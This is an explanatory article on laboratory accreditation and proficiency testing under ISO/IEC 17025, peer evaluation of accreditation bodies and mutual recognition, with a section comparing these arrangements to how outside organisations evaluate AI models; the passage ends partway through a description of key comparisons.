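# Laboratory accreditation and proficiency testing, and what they offer the evaluation of AI

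## What is there to check about a laboratory, and who does the checking?

Laboratory accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory is competent to do specified tests or calibrations (a calibration compares an instrument with a reference of known value). An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or NVLAP in the United States, grants it after its assessors have examined the laboratory. The assessors generally use ISO/IEC 17025, a standard published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Accreditation is used alongside proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends the same material to many laboratories and judges each one on the result it sends back. Food producers, textile makers and forensic services depend on laboratories that work under these arrangements. The same arrangements have also come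 up in the debate over how outside organisations evaluate AI models, which is a newer kind of testing.

### A number the customer cannot check

Lead in drinking water is a convenient first example. Nobody can see or taste lead at the concentrations that matter, so a water company fills a bottle, sends it to a laboratory and gets back a number. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets an "action level" for lead, and a water system has to act when more than a tenth of its tap samples exceed it. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations for Lead and Copper* (2024) lowers that level to 0.010 milligrams per litre, or 10 micrograms per litre (µg/L).

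Suppose the laboratory reports 9 µg/L, which looks fine, but the water really contains 11 (both figures are invented). How would anyone find out?

The obvious check is to measure again. The chemist runs the same bottle five times in one morning and gets 8.8, 9.0, 9.1, 8.9 and 9.2. The readings agree closely, and their spread, a standard deviation of about 0.16, is the laboratory's repeatability. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* lists the conditions for it as the same procedure, operators, measuring system and location, with the repeats close together in time. But the average is 9.0, which is 2 below the true value. This systematic difference is called bias, and more repeats will not reveal it. Perhaps some water has evaporated from the solution used to calibrate the instrument, so that the solution holds about a fifth more lead than its label states. Every reading is then low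 by the same proportion, whether the chemist measures this morning or next month.

A different laboratory, with its own calibration solution, would probably not share the fault. Suppose five laboratories, including the first, apply the same method to bottles of the same water and report 9.0, 10.6, 10.9, 11.3 and 12.1. The standard deviation is now about 1.1, seven times that of the first laboratory's repeats. Someone who had seen only those repeats would have badly overrated the precision of the first laboratory's result. This wider spread between laboratories is called reproducibility. The definition in the field's standard dictionary, JCGM's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012), also covers different procedures, but the narrower sense, one method in several laboratories, is the useful one here.

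A careful laboratory reports something like 9.0 ± 1.5 µg/L rather than 9.0 alone. The 1.5 expresses measurement uncertainty, the range of values that one could reasonably attribute to the lead in that bottle. Here the range runs from 7.5 to 10.5, so the customer can see that it includes the action level. Under the JCGM definition, though, the uncertainty is "based on the information used", and the chemist does not know that some of the sample evaporated. The range therefore does not account for the evaporation, and the true value of 11 lies outside it.

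Traceability is the main protection against this sort of error. A result is traceable when an unbroken chain of calibrations links it to a reference such as a unit of the International System of Units (SI). For lead, the chain runs from the instrument to the calibration solution, then to the more accurate reference that the solution's producer relied on, and so on up to a national standard. The evaporated bottle is a break in the chain. Assessors from an accreditation body can find the break by checking how the laboratory stores and dates its solutions, and organisers of proficiency tests can find it by sending a sample whose lead content they already know.

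American drinking-water laboratories have to pass tests on such samples. Under the federal regulation reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Analytical methods*, a laboratory's result for lead must fall within 30 percent of the actual amount if the sample contains at least 5 µg/L. For a sample at 11 µg/L, that allows anything from 7.7 to 14.3 µg/L, so the laboratory with the evaporated solution would pass. The tolerance for copper is only 10 percent, but it applies from 50 µg/L upwards. The tolerance for lead is probably wider because such small amounts are hard to measure. Still, a laboratory can meet the requirement and report that water is below the action level when it is above it, or the reverse.

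### Competence, validity and acceptability

People who ask whether a test result is any good often treat three separate questions as one: whether the laboratory is competent, whether the method is valid, and whether the tested item is acceptable.

The laboratory in the example used a sound method but fell short on competence, because it didn't look after a bottle properly. The reverse can easily happen. A method that detects only dissolved lead will miss particles that have flaked off a pipe, so even a very skilled chemist who follows it will report too little lead. Method validation, meaning evidence that a method is fit for its intended use, is supposed to catch that. Good chemists and good methods still can't settle how much lead is acceptable in water from a kitchen tap. That depends on medical evidence, the cost of replacing pipes, and ultimately a decision by somebody with the authority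 to make it.

EPA answers the three questions by separate means. To establish competence, a laboratory needs approval from EPA or its state, according to EPA's *Learn About Laboratory Certification for Drinking Water*. It has to pass periodic on-site audits and, at least once a year, successfully analyse a proficiency sample for each method and each substance it wants the approval to cover. For validity, the laboratory must use methods that EPA has approved. EPA uses the action level to judge acceptability.

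Accreditation is mainly a check on a laboratory's competence. It also partly covers validity, because ISO/IEC 17025 has requirements on how a laboratory selects, verifies and validates its methods. It has almost nothing to do with whether the item tested is acceptable, and a laboratory that correctly finds water undrinkable has done its job. A buyer who reads "tested by an accredited laboratory" on a product therefore can't tell from those words which properties the laboratory tested or what it found.

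### Who vouches for whom

Customers who cannot judge a laboratory themselves can ask who has assessed it. In Britain this is normally UKAS, the national accreditation body. According to UKAS's *Spotlight on accreditation standards*, a laboratory can ask for a preliminary visit to find gaps. It then undergoes an initial assessment against the standard, followed by surveillance every year and a full reassessment every four years. An accredited laboratory receives a scope of accreditation, which lists the tests, items and ranges for which UKAS has found it competent. Accreditation covers only what is on the list, so a laboratory accredited to test for lead in water may not be accredited to test for lead in soil.

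UKAS also warns that laboratories without accreditation may have inexperienced staff, no formal complaints procedure and unreliable results. This is plausible, but UKAS has an interest in promoting accreditation and offers no figures. Whether accredited laboratories measure better is an empirical question.

The chain of checking ends with accreditation bodies such as UKAS, which assess one another. According to ILAC, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, its member bodies work to a standard for accreditation bodies, ISO/IEC 17011, and accredit the organisers of proficiency tests under ISO/IEC 17043. They accept each other's accreditations as equivalent under a mutual recognition arrangement, so a laboratory's report can be used in another country without repeating the tests. The arrangement took effect on 31 January 2001, and Quality Magazine's *Lab accreditors reach international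 agreement* reported that 36 bodies from 28 economies originally signed it.

Accreditation is easy to confuse with certification. In the usual terminology, certification is a statement by an independent body that a product, a person or a management system meets a standard. A company's certificate under ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, is decent evidence that it keeps its procedures in order, but not that anyone there can measure lead. LIMSwiki's *ISO/IEC 17025*, an entry in an online reference work for laboratories, draws the same distinction, saying that the laboratory standard shares a lot with the ISO 9000 family and adds competence. The confusion is made worse because the bodies that issue certificates may themselves be accredited for that work. EPA also uses "certification" for its approval of drinking-water laboratories, although it examines their competence in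 named methods, which most of the world would call accreditation.

A laboratory can be accredited without being independent of the company whose products it tests. ISO describes the standard as suitable for laboratories owned and run by government, industry or any other organisation, so a paint manufacturer's own laboratory can gain accreditation for tests on its own paint. The standard does require impartiality, and an assessor will ask how the laboratory protects its chemists from pressure by the sales department. Using an independent laboratory removes one conflict of interest, but may introduce another if the manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory. Independence is also separate from competence, and a laboratory with no stake in the result can still get it wrong because some of the liquid in a bottle has evaporated.

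### How the system came about

The first national accreditation body was Australia's National Association of Testing Authorities (NATA), whose council first met in February 1947. NATA's *Laboratory Accreditation in Australia* (1998) sets out the criteria it adopted in 1948. Supervisors had to have proper qualifications and experience, and other staff had to be suited to their work. Assessors also looked at supervision, records, the checking of calculations, the state of the equipment, and whether the laboratory had recently calibrated its instruments against national standards. The list is much like the modern one, except that it did not mention the test report, the one thing a customer sees, which the history calls a serious omission. The criteria also dealt only with how a laboratory worked, not with whether its results were right, and NATA did not launch its formal proficiency testing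 scheme until 1981. Manufacturers were divided over NATA. Their national association withdrew its representative from the council in 1950, while cement makers, who had struggled for years to reconcile their test results with those of government laboratories, saw accreditation as the logical solution.

Other countries followed slowly. Britain set up a service for calibration laboratories in 1966, New Zealand a scheme for testing laboratories in 1972 and Denmark a national scheme in 1973. The conference that became ILAC met in 1977 to deal with tests as barriers to trade, and in 1978 ISO issued Guide 25, the first international set of requirements for laboratories. NATA maintains that the guide was based on its own early registration requirements. ISO revised the guide in 1982 and 1990 and made it a full standard, ISO/IEC 17025, in 1999. A 2005 edition mostly aligned the wording with ISO 9001,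 and a 2017 edition gave more weight to information technology and to results over prescribed steps.

### AI evaluators

An AI evaluator is an organisation that tests AI models or systems and reports on their capabilities, safeguards or behaviour. It might give a model a few hundred tasks, such as finding an exploitable flaw in software, count how often the model succeeds, and report what the score implies about the risk of releasing it. The score depends heavily on elicitation, which is the prompts, tools and effort the evaluator uses to draw out the model's best performance. Two evaluators that use different elicitation can get different scores from the same model, much as two chemists with different calibration solutions can get different readings from the same water.

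Some evaluators are government bodies. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The developers may hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The private organisations that specialise in this work are a much younger field, and the same study found that all of them are in the United States and Britain.

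The question of who checks the evaluators became pressing in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September the White House released an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), and several US states have begun to write outside assessment into law.

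These plans are thin on all three questions compared with the arrangements for lead in water. On competence, the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) pointed this out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the gap is real. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys in which auditors lacked shared standards and tools, and notes that developers decide who gets access to their models. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) describes AI safety claims as resting entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, given the government institutes, but the description fits the auditors the six companies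 are about to hire.

AI assessment does no better on validity. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure, and auditors have no equivalent of EPA's list of approved methods. As for acceptability, the accord's signatories have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their technical safety controls in place. Stan describes these as internal standards, which is roughly like letting each water company choose its own action level for lead.

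## What must a laboratory show to be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025?

The current edition of ISO/IEC 17025, ISO's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), has about 30 pages, with its requirements in clauses 4 to 8. It contains no test methods and does not specify how accurate a result must be, because it has to apply both to a laboratory that measures lead in water and to one that tests car radios with electrical pulses. Published methods, customers and regulators set the required accuracy. An applicant must therefore show both that it meets the general clauses and that it can perform the particular tests it wants on its scope of accreditation.

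### Impartiality, staff and equipment

Clause 4 covers impartiality and confidentiality. A laboratory must continually look for risks to its impartiality, such as those from its owners, its finances or the sales commissions it pays, and be able to show how it removes or reduces each one. ISO took its definition of impartiality from the standard for certification bodies but deleted "independence" from the list of related terms, which is consistent with letting a manufacturer's own laboratory qualify. The duty to look for these risks appeared only as a note in the previous edition, according to PJLA's *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Working Document* (2017), a checklist that an American accreditation body gives its assessors.

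The laboratory must keep nearly everything it learns about a customer confidential, and must tell the customer in advance what it intends to publish. A laboratory that finds a dangerous fault in a product therefore reports it to the customer and normally to nobody else, unless the law or the contract requires or allows disclosure.

Clause 5 requires the laboratory to be a legal entity or a defined part of one, so that somebody is legally responsible for its work. The laboratory must also write down the range of activities for which it claims to meet the standard, leaving out any work it regularly passes to others.

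Clause 6 covers resources. The laboratory sets out the education, training and experience needed for every job that affects results, and authorises particular people for particular tasks. A chemist might be authorised to run the lead analysis but not to release the report. "Equipment" includes software, reference data and chemicals, so it would cover the evaporated calibration solution in the lead example. The laboratory should have had a procedure for storing the solution and a label showing how long it was valid. Once the readings looked doubtful, it should have taken the solution out of use and worked out how the fault had affected its results.

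The same clause requires traceability. A laboratory can link its results to SI units through a competent calibration laboratory, through certified reference materials, or by realising the unit directly and comparing it with national or international standards. Some quantities cannot be linked to SI units. The octane number of petrol, for example, is defined only in relation to a specified engine test. For these quantities, ISO accepts other references, including specified methods and consensus standards, if they are clearly described and accepted as fit for the intended use.

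### From request to report

Clause 7 covers a job from the contract onward. If the customer wants a verdict such as pass or fail, the customer and the laboratory must first agree on a decision rule, which sets how measurement uncertainty counts in the verdict. The choice of rule can change the verdict. Take the result of 9.0 ± 1.5 µg/L from the lead example and a limit of 10. Under simple acceptance, the laboratory passes any result *x* that is no higher than the limit *L*, so 9.0 passes. Under a stricter rule, it subtracts the uncertainty *U* from the limit and passes only results where *x* ≤ *L* − *U*. The threshold is then 8.5, so 9.0 does not pass. The standard does not favour either rule, but it requires the laboratory to document the one it uses, along with the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting an item, unless the customer or a regulation has prescribed the rule.

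The laboratory also needs a method. If the customer does not name one, the laboratory chooses one and tells the customer which. If the customer asks for an outdated method, the laboratory must say so. ISO recommends published methods but permits laboratories to modify them or develop their own.

A laboratory must verify a published method before using it, and must validate a method it develops itself. Verification means providing evidence that something meets specified requirements. Validation also requires showing that those requirements are adequate for the intended use, which accounts for most of the extra work.

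Suppose that, under a published method for measuring lead, a laboratory should be able to detect 1 µg/L and recover 90 to 110 percent of any lead added to a sample (the figures are invented). A laboratory that adopts the method can run some blanks and some samples with added lead, check that it reaches those figures, and keep the record. It does not have to establish that 1 µg/L is low enough for drinking water or that dissolved iron won't interfere with the reading. The method's publisher should already have done that, often with data from many laboratories.

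A laboratory that uses its own method has to validate it itself. The techniques on PJLA's checklist include measuring bias and precision with reference materials, varying conditions such as temperature to see whether the result holds, and comparing results with another validated method or with other laboratories. The laboratory then keeps a record of the requirements, the results and a statement that the method is fit for its use. It must do similar work if it modifies a published method or uses one outside its intended scope. ISO's example is a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water that someone wants to use on human blood serum.

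Under this lighter duty, a laboratory can successfully verify a method that misses lead particles, and go on missing them. An assessor could object that the method is inappropriate for the job, since the standard requires appropriate methods, but is probably less likely to object to a recognised method.

Sampling can matter as much as the analysis. Water that has stood in the pipes overnight usually holds more lead than water from a tap that has been running, so a laboratory could correctly report quite different lead levels for the same kitchen. A laboratory that takes its own samples must have a sampling plan and method, and must record who took each sample, where and when. If the customer took the sample, the report must state that the results apply to the sample as received.

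Technical records must hold enough detail for someone to repeat the test under conditions close to the original. Staff must record observations as they make them. Anyone who later corrects an entry must keep the original and record their name and the date of the change.

Clause 7.6 requires the laboratory to identify the significant contributions to measurement uncertainty. The usual procedure expresses each contribution as a standard deviation, adds the squares and takes the square root. The ±1.5 µg/L in the lead example could have come from three contributions, again invented. The scatter of the five readings gives 0.07, which is their standard deviation of 0.16 divided by √5. The calibration solution gives 0.45 and the preparation of the sample 0.60. The combined figure is

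*u* = √(0.07² + 0.45² + 0.60²) ≈ 0.75 µg/L

Chemists usually double *u* to get a range that should include the true value about 95 percent of the time, so *U* = 2*u* ≈ 1.5. Taking a hundred readings instead of five would barely change the total, because nearly all of it comes from the other two contributions. The sum is valid only if the contributions are independent and the list is complete, and this list omits the evaporation.

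If a test doesn't allow such a calculation, the laboratory may estimate the uncertainty from theory or from experience with the method. If a well-recognised method limits the main sources of uncertainty and prescribes how to present the results, the laboratory only has to follow it.

Clause 7.7, on ensuring that results are valid, requires checks that can catch the laboratory's own mistakes. Suppose the chemist buys a control sample known to hold 10 µg/L and charts a measurement of it every morning. As the calibration solution evaporates, the reading falls towards 8.3, and the chart shows the drift. But if the chemist had made the control sample from the same faulty solution, the two errors would cancel and the chart would show 10 every day. The standard lists many possible checks, including blind samples, repeat tests and retests of stored items, and the laboratory chooses the appropriate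 ones. An assessor has to judge whether the chosen checks would catch the likely faults. The laboratory must also compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can, often through proficiency tests.

The report must identify the method, the item, the dates and the person who authorised the report, and state that the results relate only to the items tested. A calibration certificate must always give the measurement uncertainty. A test report must give it only if it affects the validity or use of the result, if the customer asks for it, or if it affects whether the item meets a limit. For example, a reading of 9.0 ± 1.5 against a limit of 10 meets the last condition because the range includes 10. Opinions must be clearly labelled as opinions and have a documented basis, and only authorised staff may give them.

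The rest of clause 7 deals mostly with what happens when something goes wrong. Someone who took no part in the original work must decide a complaint, or at least review the decision. A laboratory that discovers nonconforming work, such as results based on the evaporated solution, must assess how serious it is and how it affects earlier results. Where necessary, the laboratory must stop testing, tell its customers and recall the work. These requirements may be the customer's most useful protection, since every laboratory eventually makes mistakes. The laboratory must also validate the computer systems that handle its data, although it can consider ordinary commercial software sufficiently validated for the use it was designed for.

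### The management system and ISO 9001

Clause 8 requires a management system, which a laboratory can set up in two ways. Under Option A, the laboratory meets the standard's own list of requirements, which covers control of documents and records, risks, improvement, corrective action, internal audits and management reviews. Under Option B, it uses a system that follows ISO 9001 and also supports clauses 4 to 7. PJLA does not require a full assessment against the Option A list for laboratories that already hold a suitable ISO 9001 certificate.

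Laboratories that already follow ISO 9001 still have to meet the technical clauses of ISO/IEC 17025, because ISO 9001 has no close counterpart to their detailed requirements on test methods and measurement uncertainty. The 2005 edition of ISO/IEC 17025 stated that meeting ISO 9001 did not by itself demonstrate competence to produce valid data. The 2017 edition dropped that sentence, but a leaflet hosted by the certification company DQS makes the same point, even though DQS sells ISO 9001 evaluations.

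UKAS's *Updated ISO/IEC 17025 Communiqué* reports that customers often ask accredited laboratories to get an ISO 9001 certificate as well. ISO and the international accreditation organisations have tried to discourage this since 2005 with a joint statement, most recently revised in April 2017. The statement confirms that a laboratory that fulfils ISO/IEC 17025 meets the necessary management requirements as well as the technical ones, according to NIST's *Joint ISO-ILAC-IAF Communique on 17025*.

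The 2017 edition will probably remain in force for some years. ISO confirmed it on 18 August 2023, according to the catalogue entry for ISO (2017), and normally reviews a standard every five years. An ILAC committee discussed guidance on ISO/IEC 17025 in October 2025, but ILAC's *AIC Update* mentions an early revision only for ISO 17034, the standard for producers of reference materials. *令和8年度第2回ISO上層委員会報告会* (2026), a July briefing from the Japanese Standards Association (JSA), describes revisions of five related standards but no revision of ISO/IEC 17025. Preparatory work could be under way without appearing in these three sources, but a new edition would still have to reach a final draft before publication. LabOnline's *Calibration standard moves to final stage of revision* reported that stage for the 2017 edition.

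### An applicant at NVLAP

The American programme NVLAP publishes its whole procedure in *National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP) Procedures and General Requirements* (Leaman and Hackett, 2020), usually called Handbook 150. The federal regulation behind it, *15 CFR Part 285*, incorporates the handbook's criteria.

A laboratory that measures the light output of lamps, for example, can apply to NVLAP for accreditation only if NVLAP runs a programme for that field. NVLAP opens a programme when legislation requires one, or when someone makes a written case that names the test methods, explains the need and estimates how many laboratories would apply.

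The application names the laboratory's owner and the people who will sign its reports. The laboratory also submits an organisation chart, its management documents, the record of its latest management review and its proposed scope, which determines what the assessors will examine. NVLAP then picks assessors whose knowledge matches the scope, and the laboratory may object to anyone with a conflict of interest. The assessors read the documents before they visit, and NVLAP may postpone the visit until the laboratory has fixed any serious gaps.

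The visit normally takes one to five days. Assessors work from checklists so that different laboratories are treated comparably. They examine equipment, staff records and old test reports, interview people, and watch staff perform tests. Suppose an assessor sees a technician measure a lamp's output two minutes after switching it on, before the light has settled. The written procedure does not mention a waiting time, so someone who read only the paperwork could easily have missed the problem. The assessor records a nonconformity and discusses it with the laboratory's managers at a closing meeting.

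The laboratory has 30 days to respond with an analysis of the root cause and evidence of what it has done. A good response would include measurements of how long lamps take to settle, a corrected procedure, training records and a review of earlier reports; telling one technician to wait longer would hardly be enough. The assessors may not be much help in devising the response, since accreditation bodies are wary of judging their own advice, and PJLA forbids its assessors to recommend specific solutions. If the work will take longer than 30 days, the laboratory can submit a plan with dates, but NVLAP will not grant a first accreditation until the laboratory has resolved every nonconformity. Serious nonconformities may require a second visit, at the laboratory's expense.

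The chief of NVLAP decides whether to accredit a laboratory based on the application, the assessors' report, the corrective actions and any proficiency test results. Accreditation lasts up to a year and is renewable. Assessors return during the first renewal year and every two years after that, whereas UKAS carries out surveillance every year. NVLAP can also make monitoring visits at any time, sometimes unannounced.

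If a laboratory stops meeting the requirements, NVLAP may suspend all or part of its accreditation. The laboratory must then stop using the NVLAP symbol for the affected tests, and NVLAP publishes the suspension on its website. Revocation is more severe, and the laboratory has 30 days to appeal it to the director of NIST, the government institute that runs NVLAP. An appeal puts the revocation on hold. A laboratory that loses its accreditation may apply again.

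### Reading a scope

One laboratory's scope shows how narrow an accreditation can be. *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2026), an eight-page document from the American accreditation body A2LA, covers electrical tests on automotive, electrical, electronic and mechanical components and assemblies at LGAI Technological Center, a laboratory in Bellaterra, Spain. It is valid until 30 June 2028. One column lists the types of test and another gives the exact methods. Some entries read as follows.

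| Entry in the scope | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Electrostatic discharge: ISO 10605; ISO 10605 (2001; 2008) | The laboratory may use the current edition of the method and two older ones |
| Industrial control equipment, with a note on field testing | The laboratory also performs these tests away from its own premises |
| Aircraft equipment, DO-160 section 18, excluding category Z (270 volts DC) | The accreditation leaves out one class of power supply |
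| Aircraft equipment, DO-160 section 19, category ZC | A minimum cable length of 3 metres applies |
| Medical devices, IEC 60601-1, with an exclusion table | The accreditation leaves out 12 listed clauses and annexes |

The medical entry is the easiest to misread. It covers IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment, but its exclusions include protection against unwanted radiation and the biocompatibility of materials. A manufacturer could truthfully say that an accredited laboratory had tested a device to IEC 60601-1, even though the accreditation did not cover either hazard.

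This is essentially a fixed scope, which lists each method separately. A laboratory with a fixed scope must ask its accreditation body before adding a method, and NVLAP decides case by case whether an addition requires another visit. A footnote in the A2LA document allows a laboratory to keep using the previous version of a method for a year after a new one appears, if the scope gives no date for that method.

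Under a flexible scope, the accreditation body approves a type of test, such as metals in water by a particular technique, and the laboratory may then add another metal or update a method within agreed limits. The laboratory must validate each change and keep an up-to-date list of the tests it offers. This suits fields where methods change quickly, but the accreditation body has to trust the laboratory's way of validating changes, and might not examine a change until after customers have received results from it.

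### What accreditation does not certify

British laboratories may print a standard statement about their accreditation on their reports. The wording in UKAS's *TPS 53 Laboratories and inspection bodies statements for reports certificates* (2022) refers to "technical competence for a defined scope" and to a quality management system, but it does not certify that the particular result is right. Assessors from UKAS or NVLAP do not examine the customer's water sample. They see a few tests during a visit and infer from them how the laboratory works the rest of the time.

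Accreditation also does not cover work outside the laboratory's scope, even when that work appears in the same report as accredited work. Leaman and Hackett allow a laboratory to mix accredited and unaccredited data under the NVLAP symbol, as long as it identifies the unaccredited data and prints a notice at the beginning of the report. A report with no accredited data must not carry the symbol. Customers who look only for the symbol can still be misled, so they need to check the notice and the scope.

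Accreditation also does not show that a product is safe. A report with the NVLAP symbol must state that the client may not use it to claim that NVLAP, NIST or any other US government agency has certified, approved or endorsed the product. The lamp laboratory may have measured one lamp flawlessly, but the manufacturer chose which lamp to send, so the result may not hold for the other lamps it makes.

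## Who checks the accreditation bodies, and why is their word accepted abroad?

A water company that relies on UKAS because it can't judge a laboratory itself probably can't judge UKAS either. Accreditation bodies assess one another against ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, because any higher authority would also need someone to check it. In this process, called peer evaluation, a team from several other bodies visits each one about every four years.

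ISO/IEC 17011 sets requirements for accreditation bodies, roughly as ISO/IEC 17025 does for laboratories. Under the 2017 edition, an accreditation body may not offer the kinds of service it accredits, or sell advice on how to become accredited. The people who assess a laboratory may not also decide on its accreditation. The body must have assessors who know each field, and a procedure for complaints and appeals. It must reassess each laboratory at least every five years and normally visit at least every two.

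### An evaluation step by step

An accreditation body in Asia that wants other countries to recognise its work applies to its regional group, the Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation (APAC). APAC (2026) requires the applicant to have operated under ISO/IEC 17011 for at least three years, using its own staff to take organisations through a full accreditation cycle from application to renewal. The applicant must also have accredited at least two organisations under each standard for which it wants recognition.

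APAC appoints a team leader, who proposes the other evaluators. They come from other accreditation bodies, with no more than one from each economy if possible, and the applicant may object to any of them. The applicant sends them its documents and a self-assessment at least three months before the visit.

The visit normally takes a week. At the applicant's office, the evaluators read assessment files and check that the assessors sent to each laboratory knew its field. They also watch assessors at work, at least once for each main standard. At a water laboratory, for example, an evaluator watches an assessor observe a chemist. If the assessor fails to notice that a bottle of calibration solution has no date on it, the evaluator can record a nonconformity against the accreditation body.

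The team leader presents the findings at a closing meeting. The applicant normally has one month, and at most three, to correct each nonconformity, explain its cause and work out how far the problem extends. In this case it would have to find out what else the assessor had missed, and at which laboratories. The team leader can accept written evidence or make another visit.

A review panel then examines the report, and the council of existing signatories votes on it in a 30-day ballot. Evaluators may not vote on a body they evaluated, and a body may not vote on itself. The council cannot admit or keep a body until the evaluators and the panel are satisfied that it has dealt with every nonconformity. Re-evaluation follows within four years, normally by a mostly new team.

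Evaluators are required to watch very few assessments. If a body has accredited 500 testing laboratories (an invented figure), they could meet the rule by watching the assessment of one and judging the rest from files. The accreditation body also draws up the list of assessments from which the team leader chooses, so it can guess which assessors will be watched. Many teams do more than the minimum. According to IAF/ILAC (2018), the global rules for these evaluations, a team of four in some regions commonly watches assessments at up to ten laboratories in five days.

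A signatory can lose its status if it fails to correct findings in time, if evaluators find a critical nonconformity, or if APAC upholds a serious complaint. Suspension normally lasts up to six months and can apply to only part of the body's work. A suspended body may have to tell its laboratories about the suspension and stop issuing accreditation documents that refer to the arrangement. Withdrawal ends its membership, normally for at least two years. Either decision can therefore hurt laboratories that have done nothing wrong. A body that appeals generally keeps its status until the appeal is over.

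### Would peers fail a peer?

Accreditation bodies have some reason to be lenient when they evaluate one another, since each expects to be evaluated in turn. The pool of evaluators is also fairly small. A regional summary, APAC (2026), counted 222 in September 2025, including trainees and technical experts. Employers donate the evaluators' time, and the body under evaluation pays for their flights, hotels and meals.

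The rules guard against the more obvious conflicts of interest. No evaluator may come from a body that has sold advice to the applicant in the past three years, and nobody on the review panel may work for the same body as the team leader. The protection against mutual favours is weaker, because APAC says only that it "should avoid" choosing a team leader from a body whose evaluation the applicant's staff recently led.

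In their guidance on bodies that apply directly to the global organisations, IAF/ILAC say that "disapproval should rarely happen", because a report normally reaches a vote only after the evaluators and a management committee agree that the applicant meets every requirement. That process is reasonable, but it means that a low refusal rate could reflect either careful preparation or leniency. To tell which, outsiders would need to see the findings, and the reports are confidential. A body may show its own report to interested parties, but they must keep it confidential too.

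To test the objection, two teams could evaluate the same body without seeing each other's findings, or someone could compare the proficiency test results of laboratories accredited by different signatories. The second test would be more informative, since a lenient evaluation matters mainly if it lets bad measurements through.

### From regional groups to one global arrangement

APAC's decisions are accepted outside its region because a global organisation evaluates the regional groups. SECO's *The accreditation network*, a guide from the Swiss government, describes three tiers: national accreditation bodies, the regional groups that evaluate them, and the global organisation, which checks whether the regions evaluate to the same standard. Once the global organisation has recognised a region, it relies on that region's decisions instead of sending its own team to every country.

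ILAC's arrangement worked this way from its formation in 2000. It first covered testing and calibration laboratories. ILAC's *Facts & Figures* records that the arrangement later added inspection bodies (2012), proficiency testing providers (2019), producers of reference materials (2020) and biobanks (2021). The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran a parallel arrangement for bodies that certify products, people and management systems. Many accreditation bodies belonged to both organisations, which already shared their evaluation rules.

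The two organisations decided in 2019 to create a single successor, and their members formally endorsed it in October 2024, according to ILAC's *A short History of the Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. The new organisation, Global ACI, replaced both on 1 January 2026 and has one arrangement covering all their fields. The regional groups still carry out the evaluations.

Laboratories will hardly notice the change at first, because their accreditations remain recognised and they can keep using the old ILAC mark until the new one is available in their country. NATA's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), a letter from Global ACI to regulators, says the old marks are expected to end on 1 January 2029 or later.

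In October 2025, according to ILAC's *Update from the Secretariat*, ILAC had 121 signatories representing 122 economies, up from the original 36 bodies in 28 economies. The signatories had accredited over 114,600 laboratories, a rise of 23 percent in a year from ILAC's 2023 figure of about 93,300, though some of the increase may come from a change in how members counted. Global ACI had 159 members in October 2025, and by spring 2026 its members came from 142 countries, according to UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI* (2026). These totals include stakeholders such as industry associations, so they aren't comparable with ILAC's 121 signatories.

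Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, joined late. It attended the spring meetings only as an observer (DAkkS, 2026), and Global ACI (2026) announced it as a full member and signatory in September. The European regional group, European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), had wanted changes to the new organisation's constitution, including a rule that no member should have to follow a requirement that conflicts with national or regional law. Members were due to vote on amendments in June 2026, and Germany may have been waiting for the result.

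### One national body or several

European law treats accreditation as a public task. Under Regulation (EC) No 765/2008, each EU member state may have at most one accreditation body. This body must not make a profit or compete with the laboratories it accredits or with other member states' accreditation bodies. A French laboratory therefore normally has to apply to the French body. It may apply to another country's body only in limited cases, for example if the French one doesn't accredit the activity.

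A laboratory in the United States can choose from several accreditation bodies. NVLAP belongs to the government, while A2LA, PJLA, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) and the International Accreditation Service (IAS) do not. Some have joined more than one regional group. ANAB's *International Recognition*, for example, lists the arrangements for both the Americas and the Asia-Pacific.

A laboratory that can choose its accreditation body might look for the cheapest or most lenient one, and a body that loses income when a laboratory leaves has some reason to be accommodating. A laboratory with only one body to apply to has few options if that body is slow, expensive or short of assessors in a new field. The global arrangement accepts both competing bodies and sole national ones if they pass peer evaluation, so the quality of that evaluation matters more where bodies compete.

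### What the metrology institutes add

Accreditation bodies could all agree and still be wrong. Physical and chemical measurements have a further check, because a laboratory's chain of calibrations should lead back to a national metrology institute, such as NIST in the United States. These institutes have had their own agreement since 1999, the Mutual Recognition Arrangement of the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM MRA). According to BIPM (2026), a report from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, institutes from more than 100 countries take part, and those countries account for about 98 percent of the world's GDP.

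The main evidence behind this agreement comes from key comparisons, in which institutes measure the same thing and submit their results before they see anyone else's. Suppose several institutes receive bottles of the same lead solution. The organisers calculate a reference value *x*ref, usually from the participants' own results, and then work out how far each institute's result *x* lies from it:

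*d* = *x* − *x*ref

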